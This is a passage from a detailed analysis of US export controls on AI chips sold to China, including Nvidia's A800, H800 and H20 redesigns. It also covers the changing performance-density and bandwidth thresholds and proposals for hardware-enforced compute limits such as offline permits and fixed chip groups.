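Nvidia could also have passed the test by reducing the chip's arithmetic performance and keeping all its links. The A100 does most of its AI work in 432 tensor cores, units built for multiplying blocks of numbers, which are arranged in 108 groups of four. With five groups disabled and the clock speed unchanged, its TPP would have been 4,992 × 103 ÷ 108, or 4,761. That is under 4,800, so Nvidia could have exported the chip to China with all twelve links working.

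Nvidia could bring the A100 under the export threshold by cutting either its NVLink speed by a third or its arithmetic speed by 5%. The H100, however, has a TPP of 15,832, so getting below 4,800 would have meant disabling about 70% of its arithmetic capacity. Cutting link speed was the only approach that worked well for both chips. It also left the A800 as fast as the A100 for work that fitted on one chip.

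Kendler explained that the rule also applied to foreign-made chips and Chinese designs that met the thresholds, because the factories able to make them depended on American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the BR100 for Biren, a Shanghai company. In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that the transfer rate listed on Biren's website had dropped from 640 gigabytes per second before the rule to 576 after it. Biren advertised just over 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 16,400, so its only practical way to get under the threshold, like Nvidia's with the H100, was to slow the links.

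Changing the website mattered because exporters had to use the highest rate that the maker claimed. But the change would not have been enough by itself if the chip could still be programmed to run at 640. The published figures do not show whether Biren altered the silicon, the firmware or only the specification.

The redesign helped Biren for at most a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence for American goods and technology. The BIS press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that factories would need a licence before sending chips to the newly listed companies. The restrictions on Biren's chips now depended as much on who had designed them as on how fast their links were.

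### Why BIS dropped the link test

In the same press release, BIS announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule, BIS explained that press reports, comments and the intelligence community had all contributed to its finding that chips below the old thresholds could train AI models almost as well as those above them. With the A800 and H800, for example, slower links made training somewhat less efficient, but buyers could make up most of the loss with more chips or better software.

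Link speed had also been hard to define. A commenter asked BIS to explain how to add up the transfer rate across all of a chip's inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, which contradicts the press release and the new thresholds later in the same document. Those thresholds use only TPP and performance density, so the reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

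Removing the link condition was enough to bring in both of Nvidia's Chinese versions. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, just over the unchanged threshold of 4,800. The H800 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which put it at 3.3 times the threshold:

H800: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The next table compares the two tests. The modified A100 is hypothetical, and the H100 and H800 figures are for the server modules.

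| Chip | NVLink and bus (GB/s) | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 664 | 4,992 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 464 | 4,992 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 1,028 | 15,832 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 528 | 15,832 | No licence | Licence |
| A100 with 5 of 108 core groups disabled | 664 | 4,761 | No licence | Notice to BIS |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,285 | No licence | Notice to BIS |

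"Notice to BIS" means the notification procedure, which gave the agency up to 25 days to object. The hypothetical A100, with full-speed links and slightly reduced arithmetic, would still have been eligible for it. Nvidia could not have known this in 2022, when either cut was enough to meet the rule. It chose the cut that slowed most of its customers' work least, but a year later reducing link speed no longer affected a chip's export status.

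The link test had also automatically separated gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 from data-centre chips, because gaming cards have plenty of computing power but slow connections. Once BIS dropped the link test, it needed another way to tell them apart, and chose whether the maker had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. This criterion depends on a judgement about the chip's purpose rather than a physical property, which means a manufacturer can influence the outcome with its marketing as well as its engineering.

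The A800s already in China still had capped links after the rule that led to the cap had ended. BIS still wanted to slow the training of large models there, and the slow links still did that to some extent. Even if Nvidia had been able to restore the links by software, BIS would have had little reason to welcome it, since the agency had just decided that the capped version was too capable. Owners did lose the legal advantage that the cap had given them. BIS stated that transfers of controlled chips within China also needed authorisation, so on its reading a company that had bought A800s freely in early 2023 would need American permission to sell them to another Chinese company a year later.

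### The A800 on sale outside China

The October 2023 controls also left Nvidia with A800s it could no longer deliver to China. CRN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had cancelled more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for the following year. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company was redirecting supplies of the affected chips, including the A800, to the United States and other regions.

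If Nvidia sets the limit with fuses during factory testing, it could still finish an untested die as an ordinary A100. Once the limit was set, the chip would be an A800 wherever it was sold.

On 6 November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced the new rule, the American manufacturer PNY began selling the A800 40GB Active, a card for powerful desktop workstations. Its chip was one that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and it was still slowed down in this card. PNY sold the card through partners in North America, Latin America, Europe, Africa and India, but excluded 46 countries and territories, including China. The new rule had extended the licence requirement well beyond China, to places such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and PNY excluded both of those too.

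Nvidia denied that the card was a way of using up stranded chips. Allen Bourgoyne, an Nvidia product marketer, told CRN that the company had intended to offer the card more widely "regardless of what happened to China". He described the card as the successor to the Quadro GV100, a 2018 workstation card that Nvidia no longer made. The product team had needed a chip with fast double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic for scientific work, and had picked from those available within its limits on price, power and cooling.

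The timing supports his account, since three weeks is very little time to design a new card with its own cooling, let alone line up distributors on several continents. But his account does not explain why the team chose the A800 over the A100, which had the same double-precision speed and faster links. Both explanations may be true, because Nvidia could have planned the card well before October and then welcomed it as an outlet for the chips.

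The card is also indirect evidence that Nvidia used fuses to set the cap, since its public statement about the A800 had not explained the method. Bourgoyne confirmed that the card used the same processor as the A800 server product. Its NVLink speed was still 400 gigabytes per second, although no export rule required that limit for customers in Texas or Germany. If the limit had been in firmware, Nvidia could have raised it to 600 before shipping and sold a better product. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may prefer to keep a workstation card slower than its more expensive server chips.

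The slow links probably mattered little to the new buyers, since many workstations hold only one card of this kind and NVLink has no second chip to connect. The card otherwise matched the 40-gigabyte A100 for servers in its main specifications, with 6,912 general-purpose cores, 432 tensor cores and a maximum power of 240 watts. But for anyone who joined two of the cards to work on one problem, the links ran at two-thirds of the A100's speed, to satisfy a test that had never applied to their country and that BIS had already withdrawn.

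## October 2023 to late 2025: limits on performance density and memory bandwidth

After BIS dropped the limit on links, a chip's export status depended on its TPP, its performance density and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia built its next chip for China, the H20, to pass those tests. It cut the chip's arithmetic speed severely but kept its links and memory fast, which led the US government to restrict the chip in April 2025.

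### The density test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put data-centre chips into two tiers. Chips in the upper tier needed a licence for China. They had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered chips with less density or less computing power, and required only notice to BIS. The table shows which densities led to each result.

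| TPP | Outside 3A090 | Notice to BIS | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

Under the 2022 test, a buyer could have matched an H100's arithmetic performance with four unrestricted chips, each with a TPP of 4,000. *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, describes this workaround as the target of the density test.

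CSET explains that if BIS had simply lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600, the controls would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates old chips from new ones because better manufacturing fits more arithmetic into each square millimetre. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 spread over 815 square millimetres. Its density is only 2.45, so it stayed outside the controls.

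The new test still left a gap for very small chips. At the H100's density of 19.4, a chip just under the 1,600 floor would need about 82 square millimetres of silicon, and ten of them would match an H100. A maker could not use this gap by putting all ten in one package, because BIS adds up the processing units on an integrated circuit. The buyer would have to connect ten separate chips and accept the extra traffic between them.

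The rule was aimed at data centres and exempted gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800. The GeForce RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a permanently slower version for Chinese gamers, the RTX 4090D, with 11% fewer cores, which lowered the TPP to about 4,700.

### How Nvidia cut the H20

In November 2023, within weeks of the rule, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which sat just inside the limits on performance and density. The H20, the most powerful at training and running large models, used the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits leads to these figures:

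H20: TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368; density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

H100: density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H20's TPP was 1.3% below the 2,400 line, and chips in that row of the table were not controlled if their density was under 3.2. The H20 met that limit because its die was large. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, it would have been too dense to sell without notifying BIS.

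Nvidia could have made a chip twice as fast if it had been willing to notify BIS of sales. On the same die, a TPP of 4,799 gives a performance density of 5.90, just inside the lower tier. But BIS could have objected to any such sale, leaving Nvidia with chips it had permanently slowed for customers it could not supply. Nvidia chose the slower design, which it could sell without approval at the time.

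Disabling cores accounts for only part of the H20's reduced performance. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* compares the H20 with the top version of the H100. Losing 41% of the cores alone would have left a TPP of about 9,300, nearly twice the upper threshold. The actual TPP is 15% of the H100's, so each remaining core must have only about a quarter of the matrix throughput of an H100 core. In the one synthetic benchmark that Wccftech reports, the H20 was 28% slower, presumably because the benchmark made little use of the matrix units.

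Intel reportedly reached the same TPP as Nvidia with an unrelated design. According to TweakTown's *Intel rumored to launch cut-down AI chips for China*, the Chinese version of Intel's Gaudi 3 would perform 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, down 92% from 1,835 trillion. Its TPP would therefore be 148 × 16, or 2,368. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* reports that this version would have 128 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3,700 gigabytes per second. Like Nvidia, Intel had cut the processing performance that the rule measured and kept a large, fast memory.

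### Why the H20 was good at inference

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100. Its NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and up from 400 for the H800, because the export rules no longer limited the speed of links between chips.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. The chip first processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt at the same time, so the speed of this phase depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then generates the reply one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. With few users, the chip spends most of this second phase waiting for data from memory.

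Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in less than half a millisecond, but reading the 70 gigabytes of parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds. The next table applies the same arithmetic to both chips, assuming each runs at its theoretical maximum.

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Process a prompt of 2,000 tokens | 141 ms | 946 ms |
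| Generate one token for one user | 21 ms | 18 ms |
| Generate one token for each of 200 users at once | 21 ms | 95 ms |

For one user, the H20 generates tokens 19% faster because its memory is 19% faster, which is close to the "over 20%" advantage SemiAnalysis reported for inference. But the H20 takes almost seven times as long to process the prompt. It also falls behind when it serves many users together, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but must do the arithmetic for each. Real servers also keep a record of every conversation in memory and reread it for each token, so the H20 keeps its lead with more users than this simple calculation suggests.

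Extra memory also lets a server hold a larger model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H20s together have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, while eight H100s have only 640. The fast links also help, because the chips in the server have to exchange results for every token.

The H20 was much weaker at training. The training step in the earlier example, which took A100s 100 milliseconds and H800s 43, would take H20s about 197. So the 2023 rule slowed the training of large models on new chips far more than the 2022 rule did, but it barely affected text generation.

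### Designing a chip for the rules from scratch

Nvidia and Intel had adapted existing chips, whereas Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, examined what an engineer could achieve by designing for the rules from the start. They identified which chip features the regulations limited, then explored the range of compliant designs and estimated how well each would run large language models. Such a search uses a model to compare designs that differ in features like the number of cores or the speed of the memory, so nobody has to manufacture the chips.

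The best compliant designs were 4% faster at processing prompts and 27% faster at generating tokens than the restricted device used as a baseline. The larger gain in generation would be expected if the rule stops designers from adding arithmetic performance but still lets them improve the memory. These gains are theoretical. A company would need years to turn such a design into a product, and BIS might change the rule in that time.

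Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well TPP predicts a chip's real performance and found that chips with the same TPP can differ widely. The H20 generates a token in 17.5 milliseconds, while a chip with the same arithmetic performance but the A800's memory bandwidth would take about 34. When they combined performance figures with limits on a chip's architecture, the spread of results among designs that met the same criteria was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical computing power alone.

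With a narrower spread, a regulator can set a threshold closer to the capability it wants to restrict and affect fewer other products. The researchers suggest using architectural features, instead of the maker's marketing, to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. They describe gaming designs that would be inherently poor at AI work, so a maker would not have to cut a gaming card's general computing power to satisfy an AI rule, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D.

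### Memory sold alone and quotas for whole countries

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package in fast AI chips. The control covered HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that it applied to HBM sold by itself but not to HBM packaged with a processor. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, could therefore no longer buy the memory for its own AI chips, while its Chinese customers could still buy 96 gigabytes of it inside an H20.

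The control also came late. According to the institute, news of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits for countries as well as for chips. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips at all. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the rule aimed to keep the countries under quotas at least a generation behind the leading AI models. The rule defined a leading model as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about ten times as many as GPT-4. That fixed number would soon need revising to keep those countries a generation behind as the leading models advanced.

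A quota makes a cap on each chip less useful. Tom's Hardware reports that a buyer in the middle group could import up to 1,700 advanced processors a year without a licence. The rule set this allowance at a total TPP of 26.9 million, which equals about 1,700 H100s or 5,400 A100s. A buyer gained nothing by choosing slower chips, since the limit on total computing power stayed the same.

The Diffusion Rule probably would not have stopped sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China, although Tom's Hardware writes that it would have. The rule kept the performance thresholds in 3A090, which the H20 fell below, and the government needed a separate order three months later to stop the H20's sale. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, although its text formally remained in place.

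### The April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, records that on 9 April the US government told the company it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

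BIS can impose a requirement like this by writing to a company, without publishing a new rule, so chipmakers had no public threshold to design for. Wccftech's *Intel Sees No Leverage From the Trump Administration*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Intel learned it would need a licence for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The Financial Times also gave limits of 1,100 gigabytes per second for input and output and 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory limit, and Intel's China version of the Gaudi 3 was also far above it. Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeds that limit.

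Link speed had returned as a criterion eighteen months after BIS removed it. The first rule covered links because of their role in training. By 2025 the government was also worried about large clusters for inference, where the H20's main strengths were its fast memory and links. The cap on its arithmetic performance still applied but no longer determined whether Nvidia could sell the chip.

### Whether Nvidia and AMD could alter or redirect the chips

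Nvidia had designed the H20 primarily for China, and when the order came it had large stocks and commitments to suppliers. It first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter, which reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61%. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter but was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of orders. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

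Nvidia could not restore the H20's disabled arithmetic and sell the chips as H100s. In principle it could have slowed them further to meet the new limits, but the result would hardly have been worth buying. Memory bandwidth would have had to fall by about two-thirds, from 4,000 gigabytes per second to under 1,400. With memory just below that limit, the combined limit on memory and links would have left about 300 gigabytes per second for the links, which had run at more than 1,000 in total, including the bus. The chip would still have had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

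TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*, citing Reuters, reported in May that Nvidia was planning a weaker version of the H20 for July. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the company could not reduce the design further and could neither sell nor repurpose the inventory. Fortune (2025) likewise described the write-down as covering chips that would not be delivered.

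In August Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, with no restrictions on the sale, which allowed it to reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the charge. The buyer received a chip with most of its arithmetic permanently disabled to meet a threshold for exports to China, just as buyers of the A800 workstation card had received slow links. An H20 could still be a sensible purchase for inference, but most customers outside China who could buy uncapped chips had little reason to take one unless it was cheap or available sooner.

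AMD had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) quotes the Commerce Department confirming that the MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licences. AMD warned in an April filing that it might take charges of up to $800 million, and its results for the second quarter of 2025 included a charge of about that size. The charge covered stock and related costs for a product made for the Chinese market. If AMD had set the caps with fuses, it could not turn the finished chips into its faster MI300 series.

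Nvidia could use a different design for new production. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China, the RTX6000D, that used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

### The summer reversal and the dispute over sales

The government changed its position again that summer. Fortune (2025) links the shift to a trade truce with China and reports that officials began issuing licences for approved Chinese buyers in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Neither the H20 nor the limits on its bandwidth had changed since April. Nvidia had written off its H20 stock in one quarter because it could not get licences. Some customers had licences before the end of the next quarter, but Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in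 China in that quarter.

The case against selling the H20 rested mainly on its use for inference. Shortly before the April order became public, the Institute for Progress argued that the controls dated from a time when inference played little part in developing advanced models. Since then, developers had begun using it to generate training data and to have models attempt problems during reinforcement learning, and newer models also used more computation to reason before answering. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, which the institute estimated would more than double the number in China.

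The institute also argued that the sales were probably already illegal. A separate 2022 rule prohibited exports for use in a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined by the computing power installed within a given space. The institute calculated that to stay below that threshold, buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. It considered this unlikely because AI developers benefit greatly from putting their chips together. It also suspected that Tencent had already built a cluster above the threshold to train its Hunyuan-Large model, but the evidence was indirect because Tencent had not published how long the training took.

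The institute's other argument was that each H20 used factory capacity that could have made a faster chip for an American or allied customer, since Nvidia could sell every chip it made. This is a good reason not to make more H20s, but it does little to justify keeping existing ones in a warehouse, because nobody can convert them into anything else.

Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei and write their software for Huawei's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July decision on these grounds, saying that the United States was selling China neither its best chips nor its second best and wanted developers there to depend on American technology. ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, cites a 2023 Huawei phone with an advanced processor made in China as evidence that China has progressed despite the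 controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes claimed that the restrictions might be speeding up the Chinese industry's growth, but its evidence, strong results at companies that supply the boards on which chips are mounted, is suggestive at most.

If Huawei could already sell every AI chip it made, H20 imports would add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. The Institute for Progress thought this was the case in 2025. It estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts for about a million of its best chips, the Ascend 910C, each with around 60% of the H100's inference speed. On those figures, the case against large H20 sales was strong in the short term, but it is less clear over several years because Chinese companies that cannot buy the H20 have more reason to finance new domestic factories.

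The Chinese government's response weakened the argument about dependence. Officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They cited claims that someone could shut the chip down remotely or track its location, which Nvidia denied. They also asked Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American processors. Given this distrust, the government is unlikely to let Chinese companies rely on American chips for long.

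*Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the United States had approved the H20 for export only in limited quantities. Debate had shifted to the B30A, a proposed chip for China that would be more than twelve times as powerful as the H20 and half as powerful as Nvidia's flagship B300. The H20 still needed a licence, even though it had fallen further behind the best American chips. When Nvidia designed the H20, the H100 had 6.7 times its computing power, and two years later the best American chip had more than 24 times the H20's.

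## Proposals since 2024 for limits enforced by the chip

When US policy changed in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of H20s that it could not speed up for other customers or usefully slow down for China. An adjustable limit would have given it more options. Several groups had already proposed chips with such limits, though mostly to help governments rather than chipmakers. They wanted chips that would stop working if smuggled, or that could enforce future rules on AI training.

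### Export rules delivered by software update

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in *Secure, Governable Chips* that changes in export rules be sent to chips as software updates. The report describes a security module, a small protected circuit, on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was genuine and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

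Ordinarily, the owner of a chip has no reason to install an update that slows it down. But a chip with the security module stops running if its owner ignores the update, so a government could tighten a limit on chips it had already allowed abroad.

Much of the technology exists. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check the chips in its own data centres. But CNAS warned that commercial versions rarely protect against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add that protection. It suggested that, in the meantime, chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely should have a simple licence in their firmware.

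CNAS also wanted the Commerce Department to reward chipmakers with easier access to export markets, possibly including lower-risk customers in China. Later that year CNAS (2024) proposed defining a set of security features that would protect exported hardware from new restrictions. Nvidia would have valued such a promise because it had lost the Chinese market for the A800 within a year of launching the chip. Under the proposal, the chip's limit could be adjusted while the government's commitment stayed fixed, although the hardware could not enforce that commitment.

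### Full speed only within a set group

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, looked for technical features that could justify exempting a chip from 3A090. One of their ideas was the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer would assemble a group of chips that exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip, and disable themselves if they detected one.

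The A800's cap slowed its links to every other chip, whereas a fixed set slows only the links to chips outside the set, so work that fits inside the set is not slowed. In the earlier example, a server of A100s took 100 milliseconds for a training step, including 10 to exchange results. If two such servers, each a fixed set, shared a training run over a link with a hundredth of the speed, the exchange between them would add 1,000 milliseconds to each step. The pair would process twice as many examples per step, but each step would take eleven times as long.

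That protection depends on how often the groups need to communicate. If a new training method let them exchange results once every 100 steps, the average step would take 110 milliseconds, and joining the two servers would nearly double their output. O'Gara and colleagues expect such decentralised training to become a larger problem for limits on groups. They also note that an attacker might need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then pass averaged results between groups for the rest.

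Broken chips are a practical difficulty. If 5% of the chips in a set of 256 fail each year and nobody can add replacements, about 220 are left after three years. A way to authorise replacements would solve this, but it would also give attackers a way to add chips.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable alternative in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips it can identify, up to a maximum number. A regulator or another trusted body could change this limit. The chips would check the limit periodically and disconnect from some of the others if it had been lowered. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open research question whether anyone can build this without leaving an easy way around it.

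### A permit to run

Under offline licensing, a chip cannot run without a digital permit. CNAS and Kulp's group both proposed versions, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes one that a chipmaker could install on existing chips. The chip needs no connection to the regulator, because its owner can request a permit by email and load the file by hand.

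Each permit states a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. The regulator signs it with a private key, and the chip then does the following:

1. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. It checks that the permit names this chip and has a higher serial number than any permit it has used before.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the permit again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
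4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts until it receives another permit.

Petrie's sample permit covers 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days at its usual 1.41 gigahertz.

The record of used permits is a weak point, because an attacker could restore ordinary memory to an earlier state and reuse an old permit. Petrie suggests keeping the record in spare fuses, which can only count upwards, but a chip may have just tens or hundreds of them. With 20 fuses and a working life of five years, each permit would have to last three months, so the chip could keep running for up to three months after the regulator stopped issuing permits. The simplest version of the design also discards the rest of a permit whenever the chip loses power, so 20 power cuts could use up every permit the chip could ever accept.

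Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. It would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, because it wouldn't need to recognise what the chip is working on.

A later Petrie design spreads thousands of small permit-checking circuits across the chip. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The circuits hold the regulator's public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets permanently. The allowance stays adjustable, but the chip can never accept a different regulator's key. If someone stole the matching private key, no update could replace the public key on the chip. In the firmware version, the chipmaker could issue a new key, but that also lets it decide whose permits count.

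### Computation caps in treaties

Some proposals would have chips enforce an international agreement. Ansari summarises one by Ramiah and colleagues, called the "Global Compute Pause Button". It would use tamper-proof chips that count their operations and halt at a set total, along with offline licensing and a register of chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

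Counting the operations on each chip can't enforce a cap on training runs without information about what job the chip is running and how many other chips share it. Suppose a treaty allowed no run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Divided among 10,000 H100s, the cap would allow each chip 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which a chip working at 40% of its peak speed would reach in about 290 days. The chip would then halt even if it had spent the whole time answering customers' questions, while a developer with 20,000 chips could train a model with twice the permitted computation.

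*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that could apply more complicated rules. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction and data transfer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements in which such hardware applies a shared set of rules, and includes a basic arrangement for updating those rules.

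An agreement that lasts for years will probably need updates. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold for models that pose a "systemic risk" has stayed at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At that pace, raising the threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would offset only about 20 months of growth.

None of this hardware is ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and cites an estimate of up to four years for development and another four for the chips to become widespread.

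The table compares the proposals by what their designers would fix in the hardware.

| Proposal | What is fixed | What can change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | The check for current firmware and, where required, a licence | The limits, and whether the chip runs | The chipmaker or a regulator |
| Fixed set | Membership of the group and the speed of its outside links | Nothing, unless the design allows replacements | Nobody |
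| Adjustable group size | Each chip's identity | The number of chips it may exchange data with | A regulator or other trusted body |
| Offline licensing in firmware | The chip's identity and the record of used permits | The number of clock cycles allowed | A regulator, or several acting jointly |
| Treaty rules on a second processor | The processor and its enclosure | The rules, including any cap on computation | Whoever the treaty authorises |

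Only the fixed set has a performance limit that nobody can change. The other proposals fix how limits are enforced but not their values.

### The case for a limit nobody can change

An adjustable limit depends on keeping the regulator's private key secret, because anyone who obtained it could write valid permits for every chip that recognises the key. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee at the chipmaker could do similar damage by slipping a flaw into the firmware. Requiring several regulators to sign each permit would make theft harder, but owners could still exploit a flawed firmware version indefinitely by declining later updates. A limit set with fuses has no key, so an attacker would have to open up and alter each chip separately.

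Another advantage of a fixed limit is that a government cannot later agree to speed up chips that have already been sold. In 2025, the United States went from blocking the H20 to licensing it in only about three months. If the H20's arithmetic speed had been adjustable, a future trade deal could have included faster speeds for every H20 already in China. The advantage is limited, because a government can still loosen its controls by allowing the sale of faster chips.

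The more durable advantage is that other parties can rely on a fixed limit. A treaty partner who tests a fused chip knows what it will be able to do for the rest of its life. A buyer knows that no foreign official can slow it down further, provided the maker left no spare fuses accessible. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes what happens when buyers lack that assurance. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns that the United States could control them through their software. In the 1990s, the American government planned to hold the keys to the Clipper chip, an encryption device, which gave foreign competitors a chance to advertise products without government access.

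Nvidia made a related objection in August 2025, soon after Chinese officials questioned it about alleged backdoors in the H20. In a statement on the company's website, its chief security officer, David Reber, opposed building kill switches into chips. He argued that a hardwired control would be a flaw that hackers could exploit and users could not remove, unlike optional software such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

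Nvidia was then selling chips with permanent limits of its own. This was compatible with Reber's objection, because a blown fuse leaves nothing for a hacker to trigger. The objection applies to permanent mechanisms that let somebody else change what the chip does, and most of the proposals in the table include one.

### The case for an adjustable limit

Fixed limits are expensive when rules change, as Nvidia found with the H20. With an adjustable limit, it could have restored the chips to full speed and sold them elsewhere. A regulator could also disable smuggled chips by withholding their permits, which fuses can't do once a chip has left the factory. CNAS adds that governments could install the mechanism now and decide later whether to use it, which is useful when the hardware takes years to spread.

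Export rules would have to change for adjustable caps to benefit chipmakers. The October 2022 rule also covered chips whose caps could be removed, so Nvidia would have gained nothing by making its cap adjustable. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* shows how a rule could reward controls built into chips. It proposes cutting the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to 200 for buyers in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, while keeping the full allowance for chips with certified security features. These could include location checks, fixed sets (groups of chips that can connect at high speed only to each other) or permits that a regulator can revoke. The proposal lost its immediate use when BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

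Burga would not use such features to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat them. CNAS was more open to doing so for some customers in China, after thorough testing. Burga's caution seems right for now, because nobody has shown that a remotely adjustable limit can withstand tampering by a state that owns the chip. Adjustable limits are therefore most promising in countries where the United States mainly fears smuggling. The chips Nvidia capped, however, were for China.

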